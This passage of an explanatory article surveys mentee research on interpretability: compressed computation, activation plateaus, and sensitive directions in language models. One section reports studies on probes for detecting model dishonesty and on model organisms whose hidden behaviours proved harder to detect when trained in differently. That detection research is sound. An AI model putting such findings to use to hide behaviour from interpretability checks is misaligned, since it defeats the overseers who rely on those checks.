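This need not be harder than ReLU alone, because M adds to what the neurons must produce in some directions and cancels part of it in others. A network with 50 neurons can lower its loss by concentrating on the directions where M adds the most. The mentees found that the neurons did lie mostly in the 50 or so directions where M is positive.

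When they set M to zero, the network did no better than a naive one that ignores half the inputs. As they increased M from zero, the loss at first fell almost linearly. To test whether M only helped training find a solution that would then work without it, they trained a network with M and then continued training without it. The loss immediately jumped to the naive level or above. They did not fully work out how the network operates, but these experiments are strong evidence that its advantage came from M.

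Lucius Bushnaq, who contributed to Apollo's list, suggested in a comment that a different loss might help. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026) follows up on his suggestion. The post is on Heimersheim's LessWrong profile, and the code is in the account of "FranciscoHS", probably a mentee named Francisco whose other work Heimersheim has praised.

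The new version drops the residual connection, which removes the leakage, and minimises the fourth power of the error instead of the square. An error of 0.5 then counts 625 times as much as an error of 0.1, rather than 25 times. This heavily penalises ignoring half the inputs, and the network learns all 100 about equally well. Every other exponent above 2 that the team tried had the same effect, while squared error again produced a network that ignored half the inputs.

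The trained network assigns each input its own combination of five to seven neurons. The combinations overlap only a little, so the output layer can identify the active input. When the team moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. The overlaps still cause some interference, which the network limits by making all its outputs slightly too small.

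This is much better evidence than Braun's model, and the solution resembles one that Hänni and colleagues proposed. So training can find something close to the theoretical algorithm, at least in a one-layer network. But the team chose a loss that makes sharing neurons worthwhile, and language models don't train on that loss, so the result is only weak evidence about how GPT-2 stores its facts. The team plans to use the network to test decomposition methods, as Heimersheim suggested in his list.

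A LessWrong author who signs as Linda has since advised against using squared error for any toy model of superposition, and notes that earlier work on representing features ran into the same problem.

### Probes and model organisms

Riya Tyagi's project is on the applied side. A developer might have caught a model deceiving someone only once or twice, but have thousands of examples of normal behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether those normal examples help to train a probe. They first presented the work at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. The Pivotal fellowship supported it, so Heimersheim's connection with Pivotal seems to predate its 2026 cohorts.

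They measured how often a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negatives raised this rate by about 4.5 percentage points for spam and 5.5 for dishonest answers, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 or more positives, the benefit almost disappeared. For spam, they also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but adding 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes began to detect the language model's style.

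"Reliable" is too strong a word for these results. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misalignment. When they tried the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives slightly reduced the share of spam the probes caught at a strict false-alarm limit.

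Researchers often test such tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave badly or strangely. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual method, which adds the hidden behaviour in a separate step at the end of training, makes it too easy to find. When they instead mixed the behaviour into the original post-training, it was fairly often harder to detect. The success of four interpretability techniques depended strongly and unpredictably on training choices, even when the models showed the behaviour to a similar degree.

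This is a problem for the pragmatic approach, which relies on realistic tests to show which methods work. Szablewski and colleagues presented the paper at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. Heimersheim is the last author, as supervisors often are, but it isn't clear whether the other four were his mentees or whether a programme supported them.

### What the mentees did next

There is little evidence of where these mentees went after their projects. When the LayerNorm paper came out, Luca Baroni was at Charles University, Joachim Schaeffer was at the Technical University of Darmstadt and MIT, Galvin Khara was at Imperial College London, and Marat Subkhankulov was independent. These affiliations don't show whether any of them moved into AI safety full-time.

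A few mentees kept working with Heimersheim. A contributor named Giorgi, almost certainly Giglemiani from the LASR Labs team, helped with the early stages of the compressed-computation study, and Francisco seems to have worked on at least two projects. Continuing with the same mentor suggests the first project went well, but it isn't evidence that they found lasting jobs in the field.

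## Mentee studies of how models respond to small internal changes

Since 2024 Heimersheim has worked with several groups of mentees to study how language models respond to small changes in their activations. The models barely respond to most of these changes, and he hopes that the directions of change they do respond to will show which features they use.

### The 2024 observation

Heimersheim ran the first experiments himself at Apollo, with advice from Jake Mendel, who had co-written Hänni and colleagues' theory of computation in superposition. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), he gave GPT-2 Small ten-token pieces of web text and took the residual stream activation at the last token, early in the network. He rotated it in random directions while keeping its length fixed, and the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached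 about 40°. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. He found no plateau when he started from a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Superposition may explain the plateau. A network that computes with overlapping features has to keep the interference between them from building up, perhaps by suppressing anything below a threshold. Heimersheim assumes that roughly 100 of perhaps 20,000 features are active at once. A random change spreads thinly over thousands of features and stays below every threshold, while a change along one feature's direction should cross that feature's threshold much sooner. If so, researchers could look for features by finding directions where the plateau ends early, without the dataset they need to train an SAE.

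He had no known feature directions to test, so he compared moving an activation towards another real activation with moving it towards a random one. Two real activations should differ in only a few hundred features, and the plateau did end sooner when he moved towards the real activation.

Lawrence Chan, another co-author of the theory paper, objected that none of this required superposition. He argued that a model that performs well should treat similar inputs similarly, which would produce plateaus. If it also reads information along particular directions, changes along those directions will matter most. Heimersheim agreed that his results couldn't show whether a model uses superposition, but replied that Chan's account doesn't explain how the model is so robust. When he altered the last layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random directions disappeared, so the layers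 in between seem to produce that difference.

### Three papers from 2024

At LASR Labs, Janiak and colleagues studied how a model's output changes between two real activations. In Qwen2-0.5B, they gradually moved the activation after the first layer from its value for the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" to its value for a second prompt ending in "in". The output stayed close to the one for "very", then changed sharply, then stayed close to the one for "in". Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly. They concluded that activation space contains stable regions, their name for plateaus, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share one.

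The link with meaning is the weaker of these two claims, because the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts shrank in larger Qwen2 models. The regions were clear across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and untrained models had almost none. Moving from one region to the next switched hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates on or off, so the regions are much larger than the zones earlier researchers had studied, in which no gate switches. The team saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

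The same LASR Labs team then used this behaviour to test SAEs. Giglemiani and colleagues reasoned that if real activations are just sums of SAE directions, artificial sums should behave like real activations. They built these by taking the SAE directions active in a real activation and swapping in others. A simple mix matched how often each direction is normally active, while a structured mix also tried to match the angles between the strongest direction and the rest. They moved 1,000 real activations from GPT-2 Small towards each kind of target and recorded where the output changed fastest. They measured this both in steps of length 0.5 (a typical activation has a length of about 56) and as a share of the distance to the target:

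| Target | Average number of steps | Average share of the distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 52% |
| Structured mix | 43.5 | 56% |
| Simple mix | 49.6 | 57% |
| Random point | 52.5 | 65% |

Structured mixes had step counts close to those of real activations, but they also lay closer to the starting point, and their advantage over simple mixes nearly disappears in the last column. When the team started from the artificial activations instead, the plateaus around structured mixes looked like those around random points. SAE directions therefore captured something that the model responds to, but the team could not combine them into a normal activation.

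They also found a problem with KL divergence, which Heimersheim had used in many of his plots to measure how much predictions changed. It gives a step-shaped curve even for changes made after the last layer, when no layers remain that could create a plateau. They relied mainly on distances between late activations, which Heimersheim had also measured.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, which does not mention a mentoring programme, Daniel Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in the earlier comparison of directions. That comparison moved the original activation towards another one, which also subtracts some of the original, and this subtraction has a large effect of its own. They instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to the original. With this change, directions based on real activations had almost the same effect over about 2 million tokens as directions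 based on random activations with matching statistics. Heimersheim added a note to his July post saying he was now less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

The better baseline also made SAE errors look less anomalous. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than a random change of the same size, which suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. His random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim used random changes with realistic statistics, and these had nearly the same effect as the SAE errors in layer 6, though the match was less close in some other layers. SAE feature directions also looked less special, since all of them beat uniformly random directions but only some beat the new baseline.

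### How plateaus form

The findings on plateaus had held up better than those on sensitive directions, but it was still unclear which parts of a model produce plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) investigated this in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, during a summer fellowship at PIBBSS, another research programme. They used GPT-2 Large and pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". Each successive layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Holding the attention outputs at their average values made little difference, but doing the same to the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely.

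A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves, so LayerNorm is not essential for producing them. However, this version was fine-tuned from a model with LayerNorm, and other parts may have taken over its role in the process.

Their explanation is that the MLPs are more sensitive at one point on the path between the two prompts, and that this effect roughly multiplies from layer to layer. If each layer stretched differences 10% more there than elsewhere, 30 layers would stretch them about 17 times as much. This partly answers Heimersheim's question to Chan about how a model ignores small changes. It doesn't explain why MLPs learn to do this, and error correction is only one possible reason.

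### Comparing directions with their mixtures

In 2026 Francisco Ferreira da Silva, at Pivotal, returned to sensitive directions with Heimersheim, using better candidates for features. A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations for matched prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In a preliminary post, *Finding features in Transformers* (March 2026), they reported that in three models, contrastive directions ended the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions did. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones.

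But a sensitive direction isn't necessarily a feature, because a mixture of two such directions might work just as well as either. In June, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether mixtures are less effective. They rotate an activation **a** by an angle α towards a direction **d**:

**a**(α) = cos α · **a** + sin α · |**a**| · **d**

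Here **d** has length 1 and is perpendicular to **a**, and the length of the activation stays fixed. At any given angle, every direction removes the same amount of the original activation, so this amount can't give one direction an advantage over another.

They make this change at layer 2 and measure how far the residual stream moves at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this response crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they find the largest response each direction produces alone and set the threshold at half the smaller one.

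Next they mix two perpendicular directions in proportions set by a second angle φ. At 0° the change is entirely along one direction, at 90° entirely along the other, and at 45° it is an even mixture. If the two directions break the plateau at α₁ and α₂ on their own, the breaking angle α for each mixture should fit

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

This describes a superellipse. After rescaling, it is a circle when p = 2, and it bulges towards a square as p grows.

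If both directions break the plateau at the same angle, an even mixture of them rotated by that angle has about 0.71 of the required component along each. At p = 2, these two fractions raised to the power p add up to 1, so the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle and the original directions are not special. At p = 2.3, they add up to only 0.90, so the mixture must be rotated further. The sine of its angle must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, or about 1.05 times at p = 2.3. If each direction broke the plateau at 20°, the even mixture would break it at about 21°.

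A p above 2 therefore means that the model privileges the pure directions over their mixtures. Error correction in superposition requires this because at p = 2 the response depends on a sum of squares, which has at most as many independent axes as the residual stream has dimensions. A sum of squares can't single out the far larger number of features that superposition allows.

For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. Adding both directions to the model's activations also produced text about a poor woman, so combining them at least makes sense. The table gives results for every kind of direction they tried in this model. MELBO searches for directions with a large downstream effect, and PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most. The last column applies the formula above to the median p.

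| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra sine for an even mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

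The effects are small, and the fitted curves typically miss the measured points by up to 2%, so a single pair of directions is weak evidence. The argument depends on 318 contrastive pairs and on the controls, which all give values close to 2. The strictest control averages differences between unrelated prompts, much like Lee's baseline, and differs from the contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept.

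The contrastive result held in six models from different families, with p of about 2.3, and across different layers, thresholds and measures of response. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered p to 2. The main model belongs to the Gemma family, which Janiak and colleagues had named as an exception without saying which version they tried.

The March and June experiments measure different things, so their SAE results can both hold even though they seem to conflict. In March they measured how soon a direction breaks the plateau. In June they divided out each direction's own sensitivity and tested only whether mixtures do worse. A direction can be no more sensitive than a random one and still do better than its mixtures. They also chose the SAE directions differently, so the June result weakens the March evidence against SAEs but doesn't overturn it.

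Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the method on a toy network with known features. The network removes noise from its inputs and has 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as neurons. The true feature directions gave p between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave p between 2.3 and 2.6. The language models' true features could therefore have a higher p than the contrastive directions that approximate them. But the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers put little weight on the exact values of p it gave. The test shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists, but not that language models use it.

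### Objections and replies

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might come from another kind of learned robustness, or from a mechanism that pushes unusual activations back towards normal ones. Either would still have to account for the difference between contrastive directions and controls. But a model with fewer features than dimensions could also have p above 2 if each feature had its own threshold. So the result supports a prediction of computation in superposition but doesn't rule out Chan's simpler explanation.

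The test also can't yet find features by itself, so researchers have to supply candidate directions themselves. This removes much of the original appeal of a method that needs no labelled data. Heimersheim reports that searching for directions that maximise p finds "pathological directions". In their post about the paper, he and Ferreira da Silva conclude that a p above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient. These search results are preliminary, and the paper doesn't report them in detail.

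Even when the method is used to check candidates, there is no independent standard to judge it by. At Nanda's suggestion, Ferreira da Silva later tried it on directions from J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token. He used 100 pairs of Chinese tokens in Qwen3.6-27B, and the results suggested that these directions weren't aligned with the model's features. Contrastive directions in the same model passed the test. Since J-lens otherwise seems to work well, he lowered his trust in both methods. This is reasonable, but it is hard to learn from a disagreement between methods when nobody knows the true features. Heimersheim thinks that language models trained to have sparse, fully interpretable circuits could provide known answers to test against, even in the near term.

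Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises a more basic objection to studying activations. It argues that methods that break down activations one layer at a time will probably find features that help describe the activations, which may differ from the features the model uses in its computations. One co-author accepted in the comments on the post that this argument is not conclusive.

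When a commenter cited the post as an objection to his work, Heimersheim replied that its arguments apply mostly to dataset-based methods. This is partly fair, because a perturbation experiment measures how later layers respond to a change, and a pattern the model doesn't use should have no special effect. But the contrastive directions still come from chosen prompts, and his reply doesn't address the commenter's other point, that true features may not be directions in activation space.

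The same commenter worried that any single checkpoint, a saved version of a model at one point in training, may contain leftovers from earlier in training or features that have not yet settled into the form that theory predicts. An untrained network is the extreme case. The commenter would rather see researchers explain how structure develops during training. Heimersheim agreed that every network will have such imperfections, and said that nobody yet knows whether they are a minor nuisance or a major problem. He wants researchers to study training and finished models in parallel.

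Janiak and colleagues found that untrained models, the extreme case, showed almost no plateaus and that the boundaries sharpened during training. Their results don't show that the privileged directions also become cleaner. Measuring p at successive checkpoints would test this, but the June paper reports p only for finished models.
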